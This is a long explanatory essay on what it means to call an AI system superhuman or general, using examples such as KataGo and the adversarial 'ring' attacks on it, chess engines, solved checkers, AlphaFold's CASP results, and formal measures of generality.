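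A handicap match can test such estimates directly. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, so he had an extra stone on the board from the start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts the value of the handicap at about 17 points of territory. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported from Hong Kong.

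PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes a series that Shin won under conditions the headline leaves out. He had a head start and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. He told reporters that after the first game he would have been happy to win once. If the world's best player needs these advantages for a close match, KataGo is superhuman at ordinary Go by a wide margin.

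### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues beat KataGo with a program that doesn't play Go well. They trained this program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see or change the network's internal settings. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

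Their first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against KataGo without search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained an adversary against the version with this rule and found a much more serious weakness.

Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The new adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. It usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

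The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, well above the superhuman threshold. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a Go novice, convincingly beat it. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional in ordinary play. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of over 600 points, which would put the adversary above 5100 and make it by far the best Go player in history.

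People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The paper calls Pelrine a Go expert, while *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research, calls him an amateur. Both are true, since an amateur can be an expert, but he is far weaker than Shin.

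Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These shares are small, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People have since used the trick to beat both, as well as the Chinese program FineArt.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

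Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a type of network that may be better than KataGo's at relating distant parts of the board.

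| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
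| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve several adversaries and don't include every result. For example, one adversary won 90 percent of its games against the KataGo from the arms race. The adversary that won 91 percent used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the others used some kind of ring.

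The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the arms race won only 4 percent when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Protecting a program against any one adversary also took little compute. But the defences didn't produce a program that handles rings in general, although people find the variations equally easy to deal with and can teach beginners how in a few minutes.

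The vision transformer result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that builds such rings, so training does little to teach it how to judge them.

### Whether these programs are superhuman

David Wu, who developed KataGo, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, says his team has started calling them "typically superhuman". These descriptions fit the evidence well, since ring positions rarely come up in games between people, and KataGo beats everyone who doesn't aim for them.

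*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, takes the other view. The Levels of AGI table requires a superhuman program to outperform 100 percent of humans, but Pelrine won 14 of 15 games.

One of the two main replies to this argument is that Pelrine needed an AI to find the trick. KataGo had been public since 2019, and apparently none of its many users had exploited the weakness before. But professionals also learn openings from KataGo, and nobody says a computer wins their games for them. Pelrine's wins were his own if only help during the game counts.

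The other reply is that the comparison is unfair to the program. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo about a million times, and no human champion has faced an opponent who prepared that much. People may have similar blind spots, but a person who lost this way would probably learn to avoid the trick after a game or two. A released version of KataGo makes the same mistake every time, so an opponent can keep winning.

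The choice between these views depends on the task. KataGo is at level 5 if the task is to win ordinary games of Go, but not if it is to win against anyone, including people who have studied the program's weaknesses. Majumdar's two measures capture this difference between average and reliable performance, but the Levels of AGI table doesn't specify which one it uses.

Under the stricter view, a program can lose its level without changing. The 2022 version of KataGo outperformed every human until people learned a trick for beating it. This is odd but not absurd, because the table defines levels by comparison with people, and people can improve.

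The problem also affects AlphaZero, which is in the table. Wang and colleagues describe separate research in which an adversary won 65 percent of its Go games against the AlphaZero replica with 800 visits. That version may not have been superhuman, and AlphaZero searched far more in its official matches. Still, AlphaZero's rating is less secure in Go than in chess, where no comparable trick is well known.

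### Positions that chess engines misjudge

Chess engines have blind spots too, but these are harder to exploit. In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose presented a position in which White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The position is a draw, but engines of the time evaluated it as an easy win for Black.

The pawns are locked together, and Black's queen and rooks are trapped behind them. Black can move only its three bishops, which are all on dark squares. White's pawns are on light squares, so the bishops can never capture them. White can keep moving the king between light squares, where no bishop can attack it, until 50 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, which allows a draw. A decent club player can work this out in a minute or two. An engine scores the position wrongly because it counts the trapped pieces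 as strong ones, and searching 40 moves ahead finds nothing that changes the score.

Such positions show that engines don't judge every position better than people do, which would matter if the task were to evaluate any legal arrangement of pieces. They don't show that people can beat engines. An engine playing White might well still make the right king moves, since nearly everything else loses. The position is also artificial, because Black can only get three dark-squared bishops by promoting two pawns to bishops, which hardly anyone does.

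To win games this way, a player would have to steer the engine into a locked position from the start. Hikaru Nakamura did this in 2008 in a three-minute online game against Rybka, then one of the best engines. He closed the position and waited while Rybka made pointless moves and finally weakened itself. In the 1997 match, Kasparov chose unusual openings to confuse Deep Blue, but this didn't work and took him away from his own style. Stockfish is much stronger than either engine, and there is no known method for beating it.

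### Superhuman and optimal play

A program can be better than every person and still fall far short of perfect play. Stockfish 8 was superhuman but lost 155 games to AlphaZero. No one knows how far today's engines are from perfect, because nobody has solved chess.

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, is solved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They calculated the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions. Their program, Chinook, therefore cannot lose from the normal starting position.

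Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Learning to Play* gives about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷², so the same approach is hopeless for complete games of chess, shogi or Go. It works for chess endgames, where tables now give the perfect move in every position with seven or fewer pieces.

Perfect play doesn't guarantee a superhuman grade either. A perfect noughts and crosses program draws with every careful adult and so doesn't outperform them. This almost happened in top-level checkers. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, lost only a handful of games in some 40 years. He drew all six games he played against Chinook in their 1994 match before withdrawing because of illness. Even the 2007 version of Chinook could only have drawn against a person who made no mistakes.

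One common scheme for grading AI results has five classes, from best to worst: optimal (nothing could do better), super-human (better than all people), high-human (better than most), par-human (similar to most) and sub-human (worse than most). The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has a table of AI's level in about a dozen games.

| Game | Levels of AGI table | Five-class scheme | Bostrom's table (2014) |
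|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Not listed | Optimal | Superhuman |
| Chess in 1997 | Level 4 (Deep Blue) | Super-human | Superhuman |
| *Jeopardy!* | Level 2 (Watson, task not stated) | Super-human | Superhuman |
| Go | Level 4 (AlphaGo), level 5 (AlphaZero) | Super-human since 2017 | Very strong amateur |
| Crosswords | Not listed | High-human | Expert |

Bostrom's entry for Go is low because he wrote before AlphaGo. Most of the other differences depend on what each scheme grades. Bostrom and the five-class scheme grade the state of AI in a game, so they can treat Deep Blue's win as the start of a period in which engines kept improving. The Levels of AGI table lists particular programs, and Deep Blue played no matches after 1997.

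## Protein structure predictors and the missing human competitor

AlphaFold has no record of matches against human champions, unlike the chess and Go programs in the Levels of AGI table. Morris and colleagues nevertheless put it at level 5 because, they write, it predicts protein structures "above the level of the world's top scientists". They don't say which scientists they mean or what methods those scientists would use. AlphaFold's grade depends on whether it is compared with a biochemist using pencil and paper, a research group with its own prediction software, or a laboratory that measures the structure with X-rays.

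The table cites AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail and compares it with rival methods and laboratory measurements, but not with people who predict structures unaided.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain has a repeating backbone, and each kind of amino acid has its own side chain. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

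1. The program searches databases for the sequences of related proteins and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is a protein, and each column is a position in the chain. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge often survives only if another mutation reverses the other, so columns 20 and 75 tend to change together. Such patterns are clues to which parts of the chain are close to each other.
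2. The program sets up another table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of positions (90,000 entries for a chain of 300). Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two amino acids are related. If the structures of similar proteins are known, the program can use them as templates.
3. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a neural network called the Evoformer. The blocks use attention, which means that the network calculates how much each entry should draw on others. In every block, the alignment updates the pair table, and the pair table guides attention within the alignment. The pairs also update each other in triangles. If A is 5 angstroms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. (An angstrom, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)
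4. The structure module turns the result into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The chain may come apart while this happens, which lets the module adjust one part without dragging the rest along. The module also sets the angles of the side chains.
5. The program feeds its output back into the network and goes through the same steps again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. On one bacterial protein, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. On ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, it rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly all the blocks.
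6. The program estimates its own accuracy, giving each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 count as very high.

The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. Jumper and colleagues used a trained version to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on the measured structures and the most confident predictions.

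AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, but adding sequences beyond about 100 improves it little.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3 in 2024. AlphaFold 2 handles only chains of amino acids, while AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug molecules and metal ions. It relies less than AlphaFold 2 on the alignment of related sequences. A short module extracts information from the alignment, and the 48 main blocks then use only the pair table and the protein's own sequence.

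A diffusion model, like those that generate pictures, replaces the structure module. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains. Because it places individual atoms rather than whole amino acids, the same procedure works for other kinds of molecules.

A diffusion model can also predict an ordered structure for a part of the chain that has none. To discourage this, the developers added an earlier AlphaFold's predictions to the training data, because those predictions show such parts as long, loose loops.

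### How to score a predicted shape

The main test of structure predictors is a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which compares predictions with measured structures. Its best known score is GDT_TS. To calculate it, a computer lays the predicted backbone over the measured one as closely as possible and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. If P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that are within 1 Å of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

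GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

For example, if 60 percent of the atoms are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 95 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4, or 83.75. A perfect match scores 100, and two unrelated structures typically score about 20.

Very different predictions can get the same score. A prediction with 92.5 percent of the atoms within 1 Å and the rest more than 8 Å away scores 92.5. So does one with 75 percent within 1 Å, 95 percent within 2 Å and all within 4 Å. A chemist designing a drug might be happy with the first prediction if the misplaced part is far from where the drug binds, but badly misled if it is close to that site.

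Structures measured in the laboratory have errors too. CASP's organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. Above that score, it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from an error in the prediction or in the measurement.

### The blind test of 2020

CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just measured but not made public, or will soon measure. The organisers release only the sequences. Research groups send in their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Entrants therefore can't look up the answers, and their programs can't have seen them in training data.

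AlphaFold 2 competed in the 14th round, CASP14, in 2020. Its median GDT_TS was about 92.4. Excluding the worst 5 percent of each prediction, Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

CASP's official ranking converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average group on that target, then adds these up. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review that includes a history of protein structure predictors, AlphaFold 2 had 244.0 points and the runner-up had 92.1. AlphaFold 2 was on average more than two and a half standard deviations above the average group per target, and the runner-up was about one above.

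The runner-up was David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had been among the leaders in the field for two decades. Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. So AlphaFold beat some of the world's top scientists, but they were also using software.

### CASP since 2020

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of CASP16, held in 2024, reports that the best predictions for single proteins were slightly more accurate in 2022 than in 2020 and hardly improved after that, although AlphaFold 3 had appeared in the meantime. The organisers think that predictions for most proteins already match the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*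 (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one group got the overall fold right for every target.

AlphaFold 3 improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2 at this task. On 12 single proteins from CASP16, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction* reports a mean GDT_TS of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2, 83.0 for the public AlphaFold 3 server and 83.8 for AlphaFold 3 run by the researchers themselves. These means are for different proteins than the 2020 median of 92.4, so they don't show a decline. Most of the remaining difficulty is with large proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 21 targets or parts of targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, and only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

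For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers therefore looked for harder cases, such as proteins in cell membranes, proteins with few known relatives, proteins and complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids, and antibodies bound to their targets (CASP, 2026). The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected the best results. The news came from the supercomputer centre, and the report gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

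### Scientists without software

If the scientist has only pencil and paper, AlphaFold wins easily. People have predicted parts of proteins this way, as Linus Pauling and his colleagues did in 1951 when they used paper and physical models to correctly describe the alpha helix, a coil found in most proteins. But predicting the whole structure of a protein with 300 amino acids means finding three coordinates for each of about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches for related proteins draws on 2.2 billion sequences, which would take a person 70 years to read at one per second.

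People are better at recognising that a new protein probably resembles a known one. At CASP in 1996, Alexey Murzin, who had helped to classify all known protein structures, was among the most successful predictors at fold recognition, largely because of his knowledge of protein families. But recognising a fold is much easier than predicting the position of every atom.

Nobody seems to have measured the GDT_TS that experts achieve without software. A rough stand-in is a general-purpose AI agent working without specialised neural networks. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 such agents on CASP16 targets. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had a mean score of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar known structure.

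These agents can write and run programs, which an unaided person can't, and they may also remember structures from their training. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested whether one of Anthropic's models could fold proteins as a human expert would, and concluded that it relied on recall. An unaided person would therefore probably score no higher than 24.1 on most proteins, close to the score for unrelated structures.

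Almost any working program is superhuman compared with this opponent. Most prediction software of the 1990s, which biologists could rarely rely on, would be at level 5 alongside AlphaFold. The grade would be correct but would not measure how good the program is.

### Scientists with software

CASP offers a more useful comparison because it has two kinds of entrants. Automatic servers receive a sequence and return a prediction within about three days. "Human" groups usually have about three weeks and may use any software, read the literature on the protein and choose between predictions by eye. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that methods with human input did better than servers for much of CASP's history.

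The online game Foldit also showed that human judgement could improve structure prediction. Baker's group and computer scientists at the University of Washington released it in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the software calculates how stable each shape would be. In a test on ten proteins with unpublished structures, the best players beat Rosetta, the group's automatic program, on five, roughly matched it on three and did worse on two. In 2011 players took less than three weeks to model a monkey virus protein whose structure crystallographers had failed to solve for more than a decade. The model was accurate enough for the crystallographers to then solve the structure.

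By 2020, the top predictors were people with powerful programs and the skill to improve on the programs' output. AlphaFold's victory over them in CASP14 is strong evidence for level 5, because most of the world's leading groups took part. If the other 145 entries had been a random sample of skilled groups, beating them all would have shown only that fewer than about 2 percent of such groups could do better. AlphaFold performed best overall, but it didn't necessarily have the best prediction for every protein.

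DeepMind had entered AlphaFold as a "human" group, and its staff intervened by hand on a few targets, but this probably made little difference. Jumper and colleagues later ran the program on 3,144 newly published protein chains that had no close match in its training data, and the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate parts that CASP often scores.

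The comparison changed as soon as DeepMind released the program, because the experts started using it. Yuan and colleagues count 125 human groups and 36 servers that predicted single proteins at CASP16. Most of the groups that described their methods used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used AlphaFold 3. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that every human group had access to the AlphaFold 3 server, so the server's results are a baseline for all the others.

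Several groups beat that baseline. The most accurate entrant for single proteins was Yang-Server, which prepared the alignments more carefully and then ran AlphaFold on them. AlphaFold 3 on its own did slightly worse, mainly because it made more bad predictions. So AlphaFold no longer outperforms all scientists when they can use it too, just as Stockfish can't outperform a player who copies its moves. But Yang-Server is automatic, so getting the best results no longer required an expert to examine each protein.

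Human judgement may still help with harder problems. For antibodies bound to antigens, the leading group at CASP16 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, though it did poorly on three of eight targets.

AlphaFold 2 therefore belongs at Level 5 if it is compared with the scientists of 2020 using every tool except AlphaFold. This is probably the most sensible reading of Morris and colleagues' phrase, and the only one that makes the grade both true and informative.

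### Laboratory measurement

A biologist who needs a protein's structure has a real alternative to AlphaFold, which is measuring the structure experimentally. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. From this they calculate a map of where the electrons are, then fit a model of the protein into the map.

GDT_TS can't show whether AlphaFold is better than a laboratory, because it scores a prediction by its similarity to the laboratory's model, so a program can at best tie. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, avoided this problem by comparing 102 AlphaFold predictions with electron density maps. They calculated the maps with the help of AlphaFold predictions and without the laboratories' published models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.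 On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models.

Part of this difference could arise because packing a protein into a crystal can bend it. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs of published structures of the same protein in two different kinds of crystal.

| Difference | AlphaFold and the published structure | Same protein in two kinds of crystal |
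|---|---|---|
| Median difference in the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Typical difference in distance between atoms about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that the X-ray data rule out | 7% | 2% |

The side-chain figures cover only the parts of each protein where AlphaFold's confidence was at least moderate. AlphaFold's errors were no rarer among the amino acids that mattered most. The publications on these proteins mention 733 amino acids by name, usually because they do something important, and AlphaFold's side chain was inconsistent with the data for 7 percent of them.

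AlphaFold's confidence scores are useful for spotting likely errors, but a high score does not guarantee accuracy. Where the score was above 90, the median error was 0.6 Å, but 10 percent of the amino acids were more than 2 Å out of place. Where it was below 70, the median error was 3.5 Å, and 77 percent were more than 2 Å out of place.

By this standard, AlphaFold is below the best human method for many proteins, at least in the details. The comparison is uneven, though, because AlphaFold has only the protein's sequence, while laboratories can examine the protein itself. Measuring a structure can also take months or years and sometimes fails, while AlphaFold 2 can predict one for a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time for the database search. After decades of work, laboratories had measured structures for only 17 percent of the amino acids in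 human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

Laboratories now use the predictions to help determine structures experimentally. Calculating a map of a crystal's electron density requires both the strength and the phase of each scattered X-ray beam, but detectors record only the strength. Crystallographers can recover the phases if they start from a good enough guess at the structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's prediction was good enough after every model based on known structures had failed. At CASP16, comparing predictions with the experimental maps led an assessor to suggest corrections to three of the measured structures.

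### Proteins that move or change

AlphaFold was built around the assumption that each sequence has one structure, but many proteins don't fit that assumption. Some switch between shapes as they work. CASP16 had ten targets that each had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and groups accurately predicted a previously unseen shape for only one of those five.

Other proteins have disordered parts, which never settle into a fixed shape. AlphaFold usually gives these parts a low confidence score, which is helpful because a laboratory can't find a single structure for them either. But the program sometimes predicts a fixed structure where there isn't one. For one viral protein at CASP16, predictors often modeled a flexible loop as a helix. Predicting how a flexible part moves is harder still. In another CASP16 test, groups had to predict the range of positions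 of a link only six amino acids long, and none of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

Small changes to a sequence also cause problems. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 is insensitive to mutations and to cutting off part of the chain. The insensitivity to mutations is understandable because a protein with one mutation has almost the same relatives as the original, and so nearly the same alignment. But a single mutation can stop a protein from folding and cause disease. At CASP16, one laboratory had measured a piece of a bird virus protein. Part of it folded back on itself, apparently because the rest of the chain was missing, but most predictions showed the long straight helix found in the complete protein.

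These failures matter a great deal if the alternative to AlphaFold is an experiment. They matter less for its rank among predictors, because scientists who have only the sequence rarely do better, although a few groups did get the shape right in the case of the bird virus. Someone who places AlphaFold at level 5 can therefore accept all of this evidence, provided that the task is to predict structures rather than determine them.

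### Tasks that no person can do

Morris and colleagues also have a more general argument that would make AlphaFold superhuman even without CASP. They use it to explain what an artificial superintelligence might do, but it applies equally to narrow systems:

1. A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms every person.
2. People can't do some tasks at all.
3. A system that does such a task outperforms every person at it.
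4. So the system is superhuman at that task.

The examples are reading thoughts from brain signals, making good predictions from large amounts of data, and communicating with animals. Only the first is clearly beyond people. Forecasters make predictions for a living, and a shepherd and a sheepdog understand each other well enough to move a flock. Programs for the last two tasks could therefore compete with skilled people.

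The conclusion follows from the premises, but a system can meet the standard with very little ability. For example, a program might read brain signals and guess which of two words a person is thinking of. If it is right 51 percent of the time and an unaided person can only guess, it outperforms everyone and is at level 5, the same level as a later program that is right 99 percent of the time.

The 51 percent program also fits the definition of level 1, because it is somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4 don't apply, because their percentiles refer to skilled adults and no adults are skilled at this task. The scale works only for tasks that some people can do well and others do badly.

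### Telescopes and weather models

Nobody can see Neptune with the naked eye, but a small telescope shows it easily, so by the same argument the telescope outperforms all humans at seeing distant planets. A telescope can fairly be placed at level 0 with the calculator because it isn't AI, but then doing something people can't do is no sign of intelligence.

That answer is less convincing for a weather model, because people once hoped to do its work by hand. During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks trying to calculate a six-hour forecast from the equations of physics, and the result was badly wrong. Computers now solve similar equations for the whole planet several times a day. Compared with a person without a computer, these models have been superhuman for decades.

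Most people wouldn't call a physics-based weather model AI, because it follows equations that people wrote. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, does much the same job but learned to do it from past weather data, and most people would call it AI. Morris and colleagues' rule is to judge capabilities, not processes, so the two should get similar grades, yet one might be at level 0 and the other at level 5. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based model on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures, which is more useful to a forecaster than a comparison with Richardson's calculations by hand.

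Morris and colleagues' best reply would be to choose a better comparison group, as they already do for self-driving cars. They could compare each system with the best experts, who could use every available tool except the system itself and anything built on it. AlphaFold 2 would pass easily because of its results at CASP14. The program that reads brain signals would fail if neuroscientists could already do better than 51 percent with older methods.

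This rule would keep AlphaFold 2 at level 5 because it beat other software used by experts, but it would also change what "superhuman" means. A new program might lose the comparison only because an unrelated one came out a month earlier. The rule also doesn't help with tasks that nobody has managed with any tool, such as holding a conversation with a whale. The first program to understand one whale call in a hundred would have no competitor, so it would reach level 5 immediately. For such tasks, it would be better to report the success rate and leave out the level.

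## How narrow a narrow system is

All the specialist programs discussed so far belong in the narrow column of the Levels of AGI table, but some are much narrower than others. AlphaGo plays one board game, while AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of many kinds of molecules. Because the general column requires the ability to learn new skills, a program that did a hundred jobs well but couldn't learn another would still be in the narrow column, along with a spelling checker.

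### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of generality above zero. They argue that we need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. A specialised system can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect many others, so rules for that field may be enough. A general system can carry risks from one field into another.

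| Level | What the system can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any field | None |
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one task, such as a single game, without being able to transfer the ability even to closely related tasks | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as playing board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Work successfully in several fields that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
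| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Work successfully in most fields of human mental work | None |
| G.5: Fully general | Do every kind of human mental work | None |

These levels also depend on performance, because a task counts only if the system does it reasonably well. Generality as Morris and colleagues define it does too, so a system's breadth can change with the performance threshold. ChatGPT-3.5 is far broader than AlphaZero at the level of an unskilled person, but at the 99th percentile of skilled adults it covers almost nothing, while AlphaZero covers three games. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name "mastery" as the standard for the lower levels but seem to apply a weaker one to ChatGPT-3.5, which had mastered very little by AlphaGo's standard.

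*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) keeps the six performance levels and adds a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General". This column is mainly for systems that reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults in at least one field and are at least as good as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. Its three stages cover one expert field, then about 20 percent of typical tasks, then about 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues gave medical language models as examples and considered them close to the first stage.

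Even with the extra column, AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold all stay in the narrow column at level 5, and a program that mastered every board game would presumably go there too. Zhang and colleagues also tie breadth to how a system learns, describing narrow AI as learning mainly from examples that people have labelled and broad AI as learning from data without such labels. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so by that measure alone it wouldn't fit the narrow column.

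### Whether AlphaZero is one system or three

The name "AlphaZero" can refer to a learning algorithm or to the players it produced. DeepMind ran the algorithm separately for chess, shogi and Go, each time with a new network. The chess network can't play Go or even take a Go board as input, because the board has 361 points instead of 64 squares. Programmers had to supply the rules of each game and a way of encoding its moves.

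Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate AlphaZero. By their definitions, the algorithm would be at G.2, since playing board games is their example of that level. Each trained player would be at G.1, like AlphaGo. The shogi network gained nothing from the chess network's training, whereas a person who learns shogi after chess can still play chess and probably learns shogi faster because of it.

AlphaFold 3 has a better claim to G.2, because one trained network handles all its kinds of molecules. But it is hard to say how many tasks this is. Predicting how a drug fits into a protein and how a protein binds to DNA could count as two tasks, since they interest different scientists, or as the single task of placing atoms. The same problem arises with Stockfish, which also plays Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Measuring breadth by counting tasks requires first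 deciding what counts as one task.

### Scoring a system in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

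*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, explains that simple environments have to count for more because there are infinitely many environments and no limit on their complexity. If they all had the same positive weight, the sum could be infinite.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example of an agent that plays one complex game superbly but has very low universal intelligence. Under their formula, its score is low because it earns little reward in environments other than chess, and chess itself has a tiny weight. Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long. Its weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is the most that perfect chess can add to the score. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, so an agent that earns just 1 percent of the available reward there gains about 10⁻⁵, vastly more than Deep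 Blue gains from chess.

This makes the measure almost useless for grading chess programs, because the scores of Deep Blue and a program that moves at random would also differ by at most 10⁻³⁰¹. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but performance in those at or below 100 determines nearly the whole score.

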